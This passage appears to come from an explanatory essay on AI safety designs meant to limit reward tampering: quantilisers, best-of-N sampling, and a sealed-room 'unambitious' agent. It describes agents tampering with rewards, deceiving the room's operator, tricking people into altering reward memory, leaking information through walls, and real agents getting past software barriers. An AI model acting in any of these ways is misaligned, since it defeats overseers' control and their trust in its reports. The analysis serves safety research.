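Designers should expect the highest figure, because successful tampering earns the maximum reward and so tends to rank at the top. They give up any ability that depends on plans too rare for the chosen fraction to favour. At $f=0.01$ the agent typically picks a plan better than about 99.5 per cent of those in the trusted distribution, which may be enough to clean a room but not to discover a drug.

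The bound also applies to each choice separately, so the risk adds up over many choices. If the agent makes 10,000 independent choices with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of tampering each time, it has a 63 per cent chance of tampering at least once, compared with 1 per cent if it sampled directly from the trusted distribution. Choosing one plan for the whole period avoids this, but the designers then need a trusted distribution over very long plans.

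*MONA* objects that it is hard to choose the right fraction and the right distribution. For the reasons Cohen and colleagues give, an imitated distribution might make tampering far more likely than one in a million in a new situation. The bound still holds whatever the true value of $e$, but designers need a reliable upper limit on $e$ to calculate a safe $f$.

A similar method, best-of-$N$ sampling, is already used with language models. It generates $N$ answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. The chance that at least one answer tampers is at most $Ne$, so a hundred answers give the same limit as a quantiliser with $f=0.01$. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a version that favours high-scoring answers without always choosing the top one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which tests similar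 methods on models that control robots, reports that this reduces reward hacking in language models. In that work, too, the hacking exploits overestimated scores, so it is better evidence for choosing less greedily than for any particular value of $e$.

### A locked room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a short horizon with physical isolation. The agent tries to maximise reward only for the current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text on a screen and types replies and rewards. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the agent gets 0 reward for any remaining steps.

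Such an agent has no use for power outside the room. It might persuade the operator to launch a company or build a robot army, but all the rewards it cared about would be final before the operator could leave. It could still try to deceive the operator for a higher mark. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because people could discover a bad answer later and be better prepared for the next episode, when they could, for example, ask the agent for the best argument against its own proposal.

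An agent confined to the room can't do jobs that require acting in the world, such as cleaning, but the setup might suit an agent that proposes research ideas. In theory the agent learns to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, and Cohen and colleagues speculate that it would do vastly better.

They raise a serious objection themselves. The rewards are "set in silicon", so they could still be changed after the door opens. The agent might suspect that the number in the computer's memory is what counts, and trick the operator into starting a process outside that later alters it. That suspicion is the proximal model again, and evidence from past episodes can't rule it out if nobody has ever altered the memory.

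They respond by building in a bias against such models. A model that tracks events outside the room during an episode should need more memory than one that tracks only the room. The agent therefore multiplies a model's starting weight by a factor below 1 for every extra memory cell the model uses during an episode. With a factor of one half, a hundred extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of about $10^{30}$. If dangerous models that are accurate enough always need more memory than the true one, a strong enough penalty makes it very likely that the agent eventually ignores them. That condition is an assumption, and a long time could pass for the person in the room before the agent ignores these models.

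The 2019 design and its later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), also depend on the room's walls, which block every known way that information can travel. A more capable agent might find an unknown one, and people can't test a wall against physics they haven't discovered. OpenAI's agents got past much weaker barriers in July 2026, though those were software restrictions, not a sealed room without a network connection.

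A leak alone wouldn't restore the motive, because the agent would still have to gain something from outside before the episode ended. A short time limit makes that harder, just as a short horizon makes fetching the cloth pointless. But more capable agents could bring help from outside sooner, so designers would have to keep shortening the episodes as their agents improved, leaving less time for useful work. Nobody has been able to test how quickly that would happen, because this agent is also intractable and exists only in theory.
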